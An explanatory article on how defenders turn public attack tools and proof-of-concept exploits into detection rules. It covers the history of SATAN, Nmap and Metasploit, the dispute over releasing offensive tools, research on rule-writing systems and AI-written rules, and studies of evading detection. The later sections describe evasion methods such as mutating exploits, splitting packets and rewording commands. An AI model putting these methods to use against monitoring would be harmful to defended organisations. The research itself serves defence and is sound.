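# How defenders use public attack tools for detection, testing and training

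## Public attack tools and the claim that publishing them helps defenders

A public attack tool is software or exploit code that anyone can obtain and that breaks into computer systems or helps its user do so. Some are large applications with manuals and full-time developers, and others are a few dozen lines of Python on GitHub. Security researchers write many of these tools, and so do penetration testers, who attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses it can repair. They publish the tools to help defenders, but criminals and state intruders can download them too. Security professionals have argued since the 1990s about whether publishing attack tools does more good than harm. A common argument is that defenders gain more than attackers do, and people now also use it in debates about AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download.

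### The vocabulary

A hypothetical hospital's booking website runs on a server program with a flaw. When someone enters a name that is far too long, the extra characters spill into a part of memory from which the program takes instructions. An exploit is code or input that uses such a flaw to do something the owner did not permit, in this case to run the attacker's commands on the server. The flaw receives a public identifier, called a CVE. The researcher who found it may also publish a proof of concept (PoC), a short program that shows the flaw is real by sending the overlong name and, for example, opening the calculator on the server.

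An attack framework collects many exploits behind one interface. The user picks an exploit, enters the address of a target, such as a hospital's server, and chooses what code to run there if the exploit works. Usually this is a small program that connects back to the attacker's machine and waits for commands. The connection and the software at both ends are together called command and control (C2).

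A detection rule, or signature, is a written pattern that raises an alert when something matches it. The hospital might have a rule that matches any booking request with more than 500 characters in the name field. An intrusion detection system (IDS), such as the open-source programs Snort and Suricata, checks network traffic or activity on a machine against such rules. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the logs of the web server, the firewall and the staff laptops in one place and searches them with its own rules. An analyst can then see that the strange booking came two minutes before somebody created a new administrator account.

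A red team attacks the hospital with its permission, and a blue team defends it. In a purple-team exercise, the two teams work together. The red team sends the overlong name, and the blue team checks for an alert. If there is none, they fix the detection rule and try again.

### The tools, from SATAN to BloodHound

In December 1993, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema explained the thinking behind SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a scanner they were writing, in *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*. They hoped to "increase security by raising awareness". They released SATAN for free on the internet on 5 April 1995.

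*A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995), a bulletin from the US Energy Department's incident response team, described how the tool worked. The user entered a machine or a whole domain in a web browser and chose a light, normal or heavy attack. A light attack listed the machines that responded and some of the services they offered. A normal attack connected to services such as mail, FTP and telnet to work out the operating system and its likely flaws. A heavy attack also looked for known mistakes, such as FTP directories that strangers could write to. SATAN then listed the weaknesses it had found and gave instructions for removing them.

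SATAN's release alarmed the press. O'Reilly's *Protecting Networks with SATAN* (1998) quotes the Oakland Tribune comparing it to randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, reported that Silicon Graphics had fired Farmer when he revealed his plan. Brown also noted that every flaw SATAN looked for was already public, though hard to find and collate.

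Farmer and Venema planned to release SATAN in stages. According to *Summary*, a post to a mailing list for administrators of Sun computers, selected expert sites would get a first version on 24 February and selected major sites a second on 15 March. The CERT Coordination Center, the incident response team at Carnegie Mellon University, examined a pre-release copy and issued its advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), two days before the public could download the program. Its staff agreed that the flaws were old, but warned that a widely available, easy-to-use tool for finding them raised the threat to sites that had not yet dealt with them. Fisher thought a system's safety would depend on who ran SATAN against it first.

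Nmap followed on 1 September 1997, in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. It is a port scanner, which sends packets to a machine's numbered ports and reports which services answer. Its author, who goes by Fyodor, recalls in the preface to the Nmap guide that he wanted one flexible free tool to replace many special-purpose ones. He adds that the first version was barely 2,000 lines long. According to Packt's *Nmap's humble beginnings*, both hackers and the young security industry had made Nmap their standard scanner within about six months. The same account says that by then Renaud Deraison had asked to use its code in Nessus, a program that checks an organisation's machines for known vulnerabilities.

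SATAN and Nmap find weaknesses, and Metasploit exploits them. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recalled that the exploits published until then relied on fixed memory addresses, did not document which characters the target would reject, and carried obsolete code to run after the break-in. Professional testers could do little with them. Moore's framework gave exploits a common design, and version 1.0 came out on 6 October 2003 with 11 exploits. Rapid7's *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012) counts 18 in version 2.0 six months later and a thousand by December 2012. Risky Business' *H D Moore sells Metasploit* recalls that people at first considered the project controversial. By October 2009 it was respectable enough for Rapid7, a security company, to buy it and employ Moore full time, as he announced in Rapid7's *Metasploit Rising* (2009).

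Intruders use three other tools after compromising a first machine. Mimikatz, by the French programmer Benjamin Delpy, reads passwords and other login secrets from the memory of a Windows computer. BloodHound maps who may log in where in a company's Windows network and computes the shortest route from an ordinary account to an administrator's. Cobalt Strike is a commercial C2 product for red teams. Its makers vet buyers, but cracked copies circulate widely.

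### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

In late 2019, an update to Empire, an attack framework that uses PowerShell, the Windows command language, started an argument on Twitter. Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer of the incident response firm Mandiant, asked why anyone would improve a tool while predicting that state hackers and malware authors would go on using it. Daniel Miessler, a security writer who collected the exchange, found the sharpest statement of the case against releasing such tools publicly in a blog post by Andrew Thompson of FireEye, which then owned Mandiant. Thompson thought offensive tools served security but that releasing them to the whole internet was the wrong way to distribute them.

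Thompson's critics said that without public tools criminals would just write their own. In *Adding to the Dialogue*, daniel-infosec agreed, but argued that having to do so would use up some of their limited time and money. Intruders who spend a month building a password stealer cannot spend that month on break-ins. The argument requires only that development takes time or money, however clever the attackers are.

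Bejtlich, in *Security community tools help intruders*, later added two more drawbacks. First, intruders who use public tools are harder to identify, because a tool helps investigators identify a group when nobody else has it. Second, when a researcher releases an equivalent of the tools used by top-tier groups, which are few and selective about their targets, even the lowest-level criminals get it. Bejtlich doubted that anyone could persuade researchers to keep their work private, but he asked them at least to publish detection and mitigation advice with each tool.

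Red-teamers answered that Thompson was focusing on the wrong problem, because he had counted a tool that automates the exploitation of a flaw as a new capability for the attacker. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a red-team reply, argues that the insecure system is the attacker's opportunity, and that defenders can remove this opportunity but need free tools to find it. Restricting access would therefore hurt the weakest organisations most. The reply also argues that popular tools are easy to detect, so an intruder who uses them to save on development is more likely to be caught. In a tweet that Miessler quotes, Amit Serper added that without Empire, state groups would build something defenders had never seen.

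scriptjunkie (2019), in *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, made what is probably the strongest argument for release: defences against whole classes of attack tend to arrive only after someone has published a working attack. The example is Mimikatz, which scriptjunkie credits with prompting two Windows protections for login secrets, Protected Process Light and then Credential Guard. scriptjunkie also valued public code as a way into the profession for people without money or connections.

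Whether publishing attack tools helps defenders depends largely on who the defenders are. daniel-infosec objected that some organisations can detect and respond to new threats quickly but most barely manage basic compliance, and proposed a survey to find out how many could keep up. Miessler argued that a tool helps if the people exposed to it can make a tangible change as a result, but that awareness gains them nothing if they have no security staff or no defence exists. Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, wanted researchers to decide case by case, asking among other things whether a patch exists, whether users have had time to install it, and whether an attacker of average skill could manage without the tool.

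The dispute continues. Patrick Fussell, IBM's head of adversary simulation, still thinks that sharing among professionals usually does more good than harm. But in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he expects the best work to move into private channels because AI models trained on public research help novices put techniques to use sooner.

### The claim in AI policy

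In early 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) requested comments on AI models with public weights by 27 March, according to its *National Security and Open Weight Models*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded, and a month later two of its staff, Cable and Black, explained their reasoning in a blog post, *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*. They acknowledged a "decades-long debate" over dual-use security tools but reported a general consensus in the security community that "the benefits of open sourcing security tools for defenders outweigh the harms", partly because adversaries will often get such tools anyway. They gave no figures comparing the benefits with the harms. They concluded from this history that society could also benefit from open dual-use AI tools. The NTIA's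 eventual report advised the government to monitor the risks rather than restrict open weights "at this time", according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary, *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models*.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor placed this idea in a broader theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue for resilience (the capacity to limit harm when shocks come) over nonproliferation (limits on who can obtain powerful AI). On cyberdefence, they write that giving defenders powerful AI tools "often improves the offense-defense balance in their favor", because defenders can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. If developers made models useless for finding bugs, defenders would lose this help, while motivated adversaries could train their own models.

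They support open models conditionally. They list "open model releases" among the measures that build resilience if AI remains a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise policymakers to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, discusses the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found vulnerabilities at a scale no human can match. Anyone could download them, and they became core defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether AI calls for extraordinary measures if society has "already absorbed" that change. They concede that earlier transitions were painful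 and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies remain under-defended.

### Absorption

Absorption means turning a public attack tool into detection rules, fixes, tested defences or trained people. The term covers only how defenders use a tool, and attackers may meanwhile do more damage with the same files.

The response to SATAN already included all four outputs. Fisher's team wrote Courtney, an early form of detection rule that watched the ports SATAN probed and reported the machine behind the scan. The CERT Coordination Center cautioned that such detectors might work less well as people modified SATAN. Fisher also went through the flaws one by one to discuss repairs. Administrators could disable a dangerous remote-execution service with a single character in a configuration file, but not every vendor had a complete fix for the weak protection of password files on some networks.

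Administrators could also test their defences by running SATAN against their own networks. The CERT Coordination Center told them that this would show them what an attacker would see. It also warned that many Unix services logged too little to reveal a scan, a problem that a trial run could show. For training, Fisher considered SATAN itself the best source for understanding the vulnerabilities it exploited, and urged every system administrator to read its documentation.

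## How a public exploit becomes a detection rule

Courtney recognised SATAN by the ports it probed. Detection engineers, who write detection rules, still work in much the same way. They look for something in an attack that the attacker cannot easily change and write a pattern that matches it.

Suppose someone publishes a proof of concept for the flaw in the hospital's booking website. The hospital's engineer downloads the script and reads it. She could also run it against a spare copy of the website and record the traffic, but she would need the vulnerable version of the server program and would have to trust a stranger's code. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 2.5% of more than 20,000 GitHub repositories with proofs of concept are probably malicious.

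The script sends a request to the address `/booking` and fills the name field with 600 letter As, followed by machine instructions that open the calculator. The engineer works out which of these details the attack needs. The request has to go to `/booking`, because that is where the flaw is, and the name has to be longer than the 500 characters the server has room for. But the attacker could use Bs instead of As, and a real intruder is unlikely to open the calculator. So she matches only the address and the length of the name, which gives the 500-character rule described earlier.

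Then she tests whether the rule raises an alert on the exploit and stays silent on normal bookings. *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) mentions three checks that practitioners recommend: small tests with malicious and harmless examples, a run over old harmless traffic, and a gradual rollout. If the rule passes, the hospital loads it into its intrusion detection system, and an analyst then has to investigate every alert the rule raises.

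### A poor rule and a good one

The choice of what to match largely decides how good a rule is. Teuwen and colleagues illustrate this with two Suricata rules for the same event. The web language PHP has a built-in function, phpinfo, that prints a page about the server's configuration and installed software. If an administrator leaves such a page open to the internet, an intruder can use it to plan an attack. Without its message text, the poorer rule looks like this:

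```
alert http $EXTERNAL_NET any -> $HOME_NET any (
  http.request_line; content:"/phpinfo."; flow:to_server;)
```

The first line is the header. It sets the action, which is to raise an alert, and limits the rule to web traffic entering the organisation's network from outside, on any port. The options in brackets describe the pattern to match. `http.request_line` selects the first line of a web request, which contains the requested address. `content` gives the text to look for in that line, and `flow` limits the search to packets going to the server.

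The rule therefore fires whenever an outsider requests an address containing "/phpinfo.", even if the page does not exist and the server returns an error. It also misses real leaks when an administrator has named the page something else, such as `test.php`, or an attacker encodes the address so that the text no longer appears in it.

The better rule checks the server's reply, so its header reverses the direction to match traffic from the home network to the outside. The option `file.data` selects the body of the reply, and two `content` options require the word "phpinfo" within 20 bytes of the tag that opens the page's title. A page with that title exposes the server's configuration, whatever its address. A `threshold` option limits the rule to one alert per server every three minutes, so that reloading the page does not send the analyst a stream of repeated alerts.

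Teuwen and colleagues ran both rules on recorded traffic, which included successful and failed leaks from servers with different PHP versions, visits to websites that only explain phpinfo, and ordinary browsing. They scored the rules by precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, and recall, the share of real attacks that raise an alert. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1, which is high only if both are high. The better rule scored 1.0 and the poorer one 0.56.

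### How well people write rules

Most engineers do not reach 1.0. Teuwen and colleagues held five workshops for 60 participants, mainly master's students in cybersecurity, and also recruited three experts from a commercial security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors alerts for its clients. After a video lecture on Suricata, the participants had two hours for a warm-up and three scenarios. They had to detect the phpinfo leak, a malware download from a link in a spam email, and the encrypted command-and-control traffic of AsyncRAT, a program that controls compromised machines.

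For each scenario, participants received a recording of one attack and could submit as many rules as they liked. The platform tested every rule on that recording and on some harmless traffic, and showed the results immediately. It also ran hidden tests, mostly on newer or more complicated versions of the same attack. Teuwen and colleagues wanted to imitate the work of a real engineer, who has to write rules from existing samples that will also catch future attacks.

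The participants produced 3,146 valid rules, which rarely raised false alarms but missed many attacks. Their mean recall was 0.59, against 0.65 for the experts. The warm-up raised the participants' average because they only had to match a single domain name. In the real scenarios, their mean recall was 0.51 for the phpinfo leak, 0.37 for the malware download and 0.52 for AsyncRAT. Published rules from a widely used open collection did not do much better. Two reached 0.67 on AsyncRAT, and one reached only 0.25 on the malware download.

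Experience seemed to matter little. Participants' scores on a questionnaire about networks, attacks and Suricata had no significant effect on the quality of their rules or on how long they took. Teuwen and colleagues conclude that beginners may be able to write adequate rules after basic instruction. If so, defenders could turn far more exploits into rules than the few experts could alone. But the study may have missed a real effect, because it had only 60 participants, most of them students with similar training, and three experts are too few for a firm comparison.

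The finding on hidden tests is more convincing. About half of the participants stopped as soon as their rule passed the tests they could see. Most of those who carried on did not make their rules better at catching the hidden variants, and some made them worse. They had no way of knowing what they were missing. Participants who received extra instruction in rule design followed the design advice slightly more closely, but their rules scored no higher.

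Teuwen and colleagues recommend giving engineers more test data, which is one reason to want the exploit itself. An engineer who has the exploit can run it against several versions of the software with different settings and record as many examples as she needs, whereas a recording of one attack gives her only one example.

### What the exploit code adds

An attack can leave three kinds of trace. In the hospital's case, these are the request to `/booking`, the payload (the overlong name that does the damage), and what happens on the server afterwards, such as the booking program starting a calculator. A rule can match any of these, but the engineer has to know the exact address, text or file name. A working exploit contains most of these details because the attack would fail without them.

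The official description of a flaw usually leaves out the values that a detection rule searches for. Shoaib and colleagues took 136 such values from rules derived from exploits and looked for them in the descriptions in the US National Vulnerability Database. They found 5, all names of products, components or files, such as "geoserver" and "template". For 38 of the 43 flaws with rules, the description contained none of the values. An engineer who had read only the description would know which product to worry about but not what to search for in its logs. The comparison understates written sources a little, because researchers often also publish long technical accounts of a flaw, which contain more than the short database entries.

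Exploit code can also improve an existing rule. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) examines a public rule that fires when someone requests the administrator page of Adobe ColdFusion, a program for running websites. At the commercial SOC in the study, most of the rule's false alarms concerned machines that did not run ColdFusion. Metasploit's code for the flaw checks whether the server answers with status code 200 ("OK"), which means it has let the visitor in. The paper uses this check to split the rule in two. The first part silently marks a connection in which someone requests the page, and the second raises an alert only if the server then answers with 200.

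One study compared rules that match the attack itself with rules that match a proxy, such as the name of a program that malware often uses to fetch web pages. Among 81 rules for attacks on public-facing software, a rule based on a proxy caused about 0.51 needless alerts a day, and a rule based on the attack itself caused about 0.10. The statistical model fitted this group poorly, so other differences between the rules probably also affect the number of needless alerts.

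An analyst at the SOC then rewrote a set of noisy rules along these lines, and the SOC ran the old and new versions side by side for 27 days. The new rules raised 167,245 fewer alerts, a 98% reduction. On a standard set of recorded attacks, they still detected every kind of successful attack the old ones had. They ignored some failed attempts, as intended.

A SOC doesn't rely only on rules that match the content of an attack. Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues studied two SOC clients that had 42 incidents in 390 days. Content rules helped detect 17 of these, and rules that match known malicious domain names helped detect 32. However, the larger client mostly monitored its domain name servers, which favours domain name rules. Speed mattered in a few cases. Rules no more than a week old helped detect seven of the incidents, and in four of these no older rule fired.

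### MetaSymploit

The quickest way to turn an exploit into a detection rule would be to have a program write the rule. Metasploit scripts suit this well because they share a common design. In *MetaSymploit*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2013) built a system that reads a new Metasploit script and produces Snort rules for the attacks the script can launch. They hoped to have a rule ready on the day the script came out.

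One way to turn a public exploit into a detection rule is a form of symbolic execution, which means running a program with placeholders for some of its values. A Metasploit script might check the target's version, pick a memory address to suit, and add some random letters as padding. Running the script once and recording the traffic captures only one version's address and one set of letters. Symbolic execution follows the branch for every version and treats the random letters as a placeholder. This isolates the text that the script always sends on each branch, which a rule can match.

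Wang and colleagues tested the system on 45 real attack scripts, and its rules detected the attacks from all 45. They reported that these rules complemented and improved on the rules the official Snort team had written by hand. Wang's 2016 dissertation, *Automatic Generation, Refinement and Analysis of Security Policies*, compares 53 generated rules with 50 official ones for 22 scripts and lists three scripts that got past official rules.

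The Snort team thought that rules covering the same flaw should be judged as a set. In July 2013, Wang (2013) wrote to the Snort mailing list that he was testing its rules with Metasploit scripts, and asked about one of them. Alex McDonnell of Sourcefire, the company behind Snort, replied that three more rules covered the same flaw. He said that each dealt with a different attack route and that together they should catch all public exploits.

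A more basic limit is that Wang and colleagues tested each rule on attacks from the script that had produced it. A defender also needs to know whether the rule catches a different exploit for the same flaw.

### Encore

Shoaib and colleagues ran that harder test on Encore, their program for turning proofs of concept into rules, using 45 flaws disclosed between 2019 and 2025. Most were in web applications or in devices such as VPN gateways. For each flaw, they gave Encore one person's proof of concept and tried the resulting rules on logs of an attack that used someone else's code. The logs for 33 of the flaws came from Splunk, a company that sells a SIEM system and publishes recordings of attacks. The researchers recorded the other 12 themselves.

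Of the 45 flaws, 37 ever received a published, hand-written rule for Splunk, for its competitor Elastic, or in Sigma, a format that engineers can translate for many SIEM systems. For 33 of those 37, a proof of concept in Python came out before the rule, by a median of 22 days. During that time, attackers had working code for an attack that defenders had no ready-made rule to detect in their logs.

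The sample limits how far the 22-day figure can be generalised. Shoaib and colleagues counted only rules that search logs, so network rules for Snort or Suricata may have appeared sooner. Most of the 45 flaws are in the sample because Splunk thought them important enough to record. Engineers may take longer to write rules for less prominent flaws, or never write any.

Encore reads a Python script without running it. The main difficulty is that the script runs on the attacker's machine, while the defender has only the target's logs. A line of Python that sends a form to `/booking` appears in the web server's log as a request for that address. Encore uses a table of 363 such commands and the traces they leave. The table took its makers about nine working days to build. Encore works out the values the script assembles from pieces, discards whatever happens only on the attacker's side, and writes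 rules for the rest. This takes a median of 0.8 seconds per script.

Exploits contain a lot of ordinary text, such as the name of a web browser, so Encore also has to pick out the parts that are characteristic of the exploit. When Shoaib and colleagues instead used a standard code analyser and made a rule from every piece of text that a script sent, the rules raised alerts on 676 harmless requests in one test. Encore writes a payload rule only for a fragment of at least eight characters that contains either `../`, which is used to escape from a folder, or one of a few symbols typical of program code, such as a semicolon or a curly bracket.

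Encore's rules detected attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws. They missed one in the file-transfer program MOVEit, where the decisive step does not use web requests, and one in Outlook, where the script only sends a message. For 31 of the 43, however, the only match came from a request rule, which shows that somebody requested the vulnerable address but does not distinguish an attack from normal use, such as a patient booking an appointment at the hospital.

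Shoaib and colleagues therefore treat a match from a request rule as a lead that an analyst can follow up when searching old logs for intruders. To justify interrupting the analyst with an alert, a match must be based on evidence of the exploit itself, either its payload or its actions on the server. Encore had such evidence for 12 flaws, 8 through payload rules and 4 through host rules. One of the host rules covers PrintNightmare, a flaw in the Windows printing service, and matches when a program writes certain files into the printer driver folder.

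Better logs would raise the number of alerts somewhat. Splunk's web logs contain only the first line of each request, so they miss any payload further down. Shoaib and colleagues recorded whole requests for some of their own attacks. Seven of those attacks had a proof of concept with a suitable payload, and the payload rules caught all seven. But only 19 of the 45 proofs of concept contained such a payload.

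Shoaib and colleagues tested the rules for false alerts by sending 27,081 harmless requests to vulnerable applications. Some requests imitated normal use, including use of the vulnerable features, and others came from web crawlers. The request rules produced 9,113 leads, while the payload and host rules raised no alerts.

In a stricter test, Shoaib and colleagues took six exploits that inject a command or expression and replaced the injected text with something an ordinary user might enter. The payload rules matched all six exploits and none of the harmless copies, while the request rules matched both. Encore's rules also raised no alerts on several public datasets, including one of visits to a NASA website in 1995. Most of the harmless traffic was old or made for the test, and Shoaib and colleagues, unlike Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, did not try their rules in a working SOC.

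Splunk had recorded attacks on 33 flaws, and its engineers had written specific rules for 30 of them. All 30 rules worked on the recordings, as expected, because Splunk tests each rule on the same recording. Encore found 28 of these 30 flaws without access to the logs, as well as 10 other flaws for which Splunk had no rule.

Encore's rules also fired on the wrong flaw less often than Splunk's. Shoaib and colleagues ran the rules for each of the 30 flaws on the logs of the others, which gave 854 combinations. Splunk's rules fired wrongly in 20 of them and Encore's in 2.

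But the hand-written rules have the same main weakness as Encore's. Of Splunk's 31 web rules for the 45 flaws, 28 check only the first line of a request. When Shoaib and colleagues sent harmless requests to three applications that both sets of rules covered, Splunk's rules and Encore's request rules flagged the same 27 requests. So for most flaws, Encore produces about the same kind of rule as an analyst, but within seconds of the exploit's publication.

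Encore can do this only for flaws with a public proof of concept in Python. CISA lists 1,186 flaws disclosed since 2019 that attackers are known to have exploited. Of these, 771 have a Python proof of concept, and the other 415 have public exploits only in other languages or none. Encore's table covers every relevant command for 651 of the 771.

### Rules written by AI models

Shoaib and colleagues also asked two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to write the rules. Each model was given the same proof of concept that Encore received, a description of the target's logs, the rule format and a worked example. The results for all 45 flaws were as follows.

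| | Encore | Splunk's rules | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 43 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| Flaws found with evidence of the exploit | 12 | not scored | 9 | 7 |
| Wrong matches on another flaw's logs (of 1,964 combinations) | 5 | not scored | 37 | 31 |
| False alerts on 2,486 harmless requests | 0 | not scored | 12 | 12 |

The models found about as many flaws as Splunk's rules did. Most of their wrong matches came from rules that accepted any web address. The only false alerts concerned GeoServer, a program for publishing maps, where both models' rules flagged 12 of 51 legitimate requests as exploits.

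The models had one attempt at each flaw and no tools, so they could not test a rule on sample traffic and correct it. Participants in Teuwen and colleagues' workshops, by contrast, submitted 75 rules each on average. The models were therefore judged on first drafts, and an AI agent that could test its rules might do considerably better.

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents that opportunity, but with threat reports to work from instead of exploit code. Its Microsoft authors attacked Linux machines, Microsoft's cloud platform Azure and its service for running software in containers, then collected the logs and set 50 tasks. One of the easier tasks is to detect intruders who use the Linux command `at` to run something later. The agent can look up reports, explore the logs and try out searches before it submits a Sigma rule and a working query.

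An agent can score between 0 and 1 on each task. Detection quality counts for 65% of the score, based on the F1 score of the query's results and another AI model's evaluation of the Sigma rule. The other 35% is for intermediate steps, such as finding the right report and the right logs.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score of the 16 model configurations, 0.637. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.624, the best version of GPT-5 scored 0.572, and the weakest model, o4-mini, scored 0.360. Opus 4.6 received 0.372 of the 0.65 available for detection, so even its rules were often incomplete or too broad. These models are older than the two that Shoaib and colleagues tested, and the two studies' scores are not comparable.

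Chakraborty and colleagues also took the threat reports away from five of the models. The models' scores fell by between 0.077 and 0.150, which is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that reports are essential for good rules. Finding and explaining the right report is itself worth up to 0.125, and the agents automatically lost those marks. The quality of their detections fell by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents could apparently work out much of what they needed from the attack logs.

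The models did worst when an attack had left traces in several places. The average score across all models was 0.585 on the Linux tasks, many of which involve a single command in a single log. The average fell to 0.282 on the cloud tasks, because the agent had to connect sign-ins, administrative changes and other events from separate logs before it could write a rule.

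## How attackers evade rules written from public tools

The hospital's engineer left the 600 As out of her rule because they are only filler, and the script's author happened to choose that letter. A rule that searched for them would have caught everyone who ran the published script unchanged, but missed anyone who changed the letter, which takes a one-line edit.

Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti (2004), in *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits*, mention that a rule can avoid such accidents by using only those parts of an attack whose removal would make the attack fail. Engineers can't always follow this advice. The essential parts of an attack may look like ordinary use, and a rule based on them then raises false alarms, as Encore's request rules did. An engineer can reduce these by adding details from the exploit to the rule, but each added detail is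 something else an attacker can change to evade it. Vigna and colleagues also point out that vendors have to release a rule soon after an attack becomes known, so they may fit it to one well-known exploit.

Intruders can edit a public tool's source code, and they can often download the detection rules too. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, warn that anyone can test an attack against the public Sigma rules and modify it until none of them match it. The victim doesn't see these tests. Attackers also evade rules by chance, when they type a command slightly differently than the rule's author expected.

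### Mutant exploits

Vigna and colleagues automated the search for exploit variants that escape detection. They rewrote ten public exploits for web, mail, file-transfer and other servers as templates. Their program made random but repeatable changes to each template and launched the resulting "mutants" at vulnerable machines. Two leading intrusion detection systems, the open-source Snort and the commercial RealSecure, monitored the traffic. A mutant counted only if the attack still worked. To check this, the exploit usually carried code that sent back a message or created a file once it had control of the target.

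Some of the changes affected how the attack travelled across the network, for example by splitting it over several packets. Others used malformed requests, which many servers accept but a detection system that follows the official specification may discard or misread. The rest disguised the payload by encoding it differently or by shuffling its instructions and adding useless ones.

Snort and RealSecure both detected all ten original exploits. But the program found a working mutant that escaped Snort for six of them, and one that escaped RealSecure for nine. The only exploit for which no mutant escaped either product targeted the Windows flaw that the Blaster worm used.

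These figures don't show what share of variants escape detection, because the program stopped as soon as one got through. It could produce from about a hundred to several hundred thousand variants, depending on the exploit. Vigna and colleagues also chose the exploits partly for how much they could vary them, and they warn against ranking the two products on such a small sample. Still, an attacker needs only one variant that works, and a program can keep trying variants for far longer than a person would. The testing company NSS had evaluated similar versions of both products by hand, using many of the same tricks, and judged them quite resistant to evasion.

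Many of the attacks that escaped detection did so for reasons that had little to do with how well the rule was written. Both vendors claimed that their products stripped out certain control characters that attackers had been inserting into file-transfer commands since 2000. The products removed the sequence used by a well-known evasion tool but missed other sequences with the same effect. Servers also treat such characters differently, so a detection system can't determine which command a server will carry out without the server's version. Even the hospital's sensible length rule could fail in this way. If the detection system stops reading a request before the server does, its count won't reach the rule's limit of 500.

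Keeping rules secret did not prevent evasion. Snort's rules were public and RealSecure's were not, yet the program evaded RealSecure more often. It worked without access to the rules and needed only a copy of the product to test attacks against, which a well-funded attacker can buy.

### Rewording a command

Uetz and colleagues asked the same question about rules that search logs. They studied the 292 Sigma rules, 41% of the collection in February 2021, that searched records of programs starting on Windows machines. These records usually include the full command line, meaning the program's name and the options typed after it.

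For each rule, the researchers tried to run the malicious command on a Windows 10 machine and checked that the rule matched. Then they looked for another command that did exactly the same thing without matching that rule or setting off a new one. They managed this for 110 of the rules (38%). They partly evaded another 19, because those rules list several alternative patterns and only some were avoidable. A further 51 looked evadable, but the researchers could not confirm it, often because they lacked the malware. Twelve rules were broken and did not detect what their writers had intended.

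All the evasions involved small changes to the text, which Uetz and colleagues sort into five types. For example, a rule might search for the exact text `vault -erase -all`, a command that destroys a company's backups in a hypothetical program called `vault`. An intruder might insert characters that the program ignores (insertion), use another name for the same option (substitution), or leave out something the program doesn't need (omission). The intruder might also change the order of the options (reordering), which programs often allow, or write a value in another notation (recoding), which many programs accept.

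Rule writers could catch any one of these changes once they knew about it. But Uetz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to write rules that catch them all, because nobody can list every way to phrase a command.

An intruder who can evade 38% of the rules does not have a 38% chance of going unnoticed, because a break-in usually takes many commands and one alert may be enough to expose it. The network's other defences may also detect the intruder. The study assumes an intruder who can choose the wording of each command, which is realistic for a person at a keyboard but less so for a beginner running someone else's script. Uetz and colleagues know of no reliable data on how often real intruders evade rules in this way.

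### AMIDES

A program called AMIDES runs alongside the ordinary rules and looks for commands that resemble a rule without matching it. It is based on the assumption that a reworded command can't differ very much from the original, since Windows still has to receive the program's name and options in a form it can act on. An analyst who saw the command would often notice the rewording.

AMIDES learns from examples how much resemblance to a rule is suspicious. It takes the search terms from the organisation's own rules as examples of malicious activity, and a few weeks of the organisation's logs as examples of normal activity. It removes the punctuation that attackers use to break up a pattern, splits each command into words, and discards long numbers and other strings that are probably identifiers. It then gives rare words more weight than common ones. A support vector machine, a standard machine-learning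 method, uses these weighted words to learn a boundary between the two groups. AMIDES raises an alert when a new command falls on the malicious side.

A second set of classifiers, one for each rule, ranks the rules by how likely it is that the intruder evaded them, to give the analyst a starting point. The correct rule ranked first in 63% of cases and in the top ten in 95%.

Uetz and colleagues evaluated AMIDES using 512 handwritten evasions and four weeks of logs from an organisation with more than 50,000 users, with the first two weeks for training and the other two for testing. It caught 358 of the evasions, or 70%, and raised no false alerts on 74.4 million harmless events. Another version, trained on records of actual attacks instead of rules, did about as well. The rules therefore seem to contain most of the information a classifier needs, which saves defenders the work of staging an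 attack for each rule.

The absence of false alerts is less impressive given how narrow the test data was. All the logs came from machines that ran a remote web browser and related programs, such as PDF viewers, for the organisation's staff, and only 266 different program names appeared in them. System administrators use a much wider range of commands, some of which resemble an intruder's, and AMIDES might struggle to tell them apart. Even on these logs, catching 75% of the evasions instead of 70% would have produced about nine false alerts for every real one.

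Attackers could try to evade AMIDES too, such as by padding a malicious command with words that are common in harmless ones. Its code is public, like the Sigma rules, but each organisation trains it on its own logs. Outsiders can't normally see those logs, so an intruder could not test evasions on an exact copy. The logs need to be checked for evasions before training, because AMIDES would learn to treat any in them as normal. When the researchers planted some of their evasions in the training data, AMIDES caught noticeably fewer of the rest.

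### Writing rules for the alternatives

AMIDES can detect a reworded command but not a different method of reaching the same goal. An intruder whose PowerShell command triggers a rule might switch to another scripting language or move to a Linux machine. In *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity*, Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues (2026) try to write rules for such alternatives in advance.

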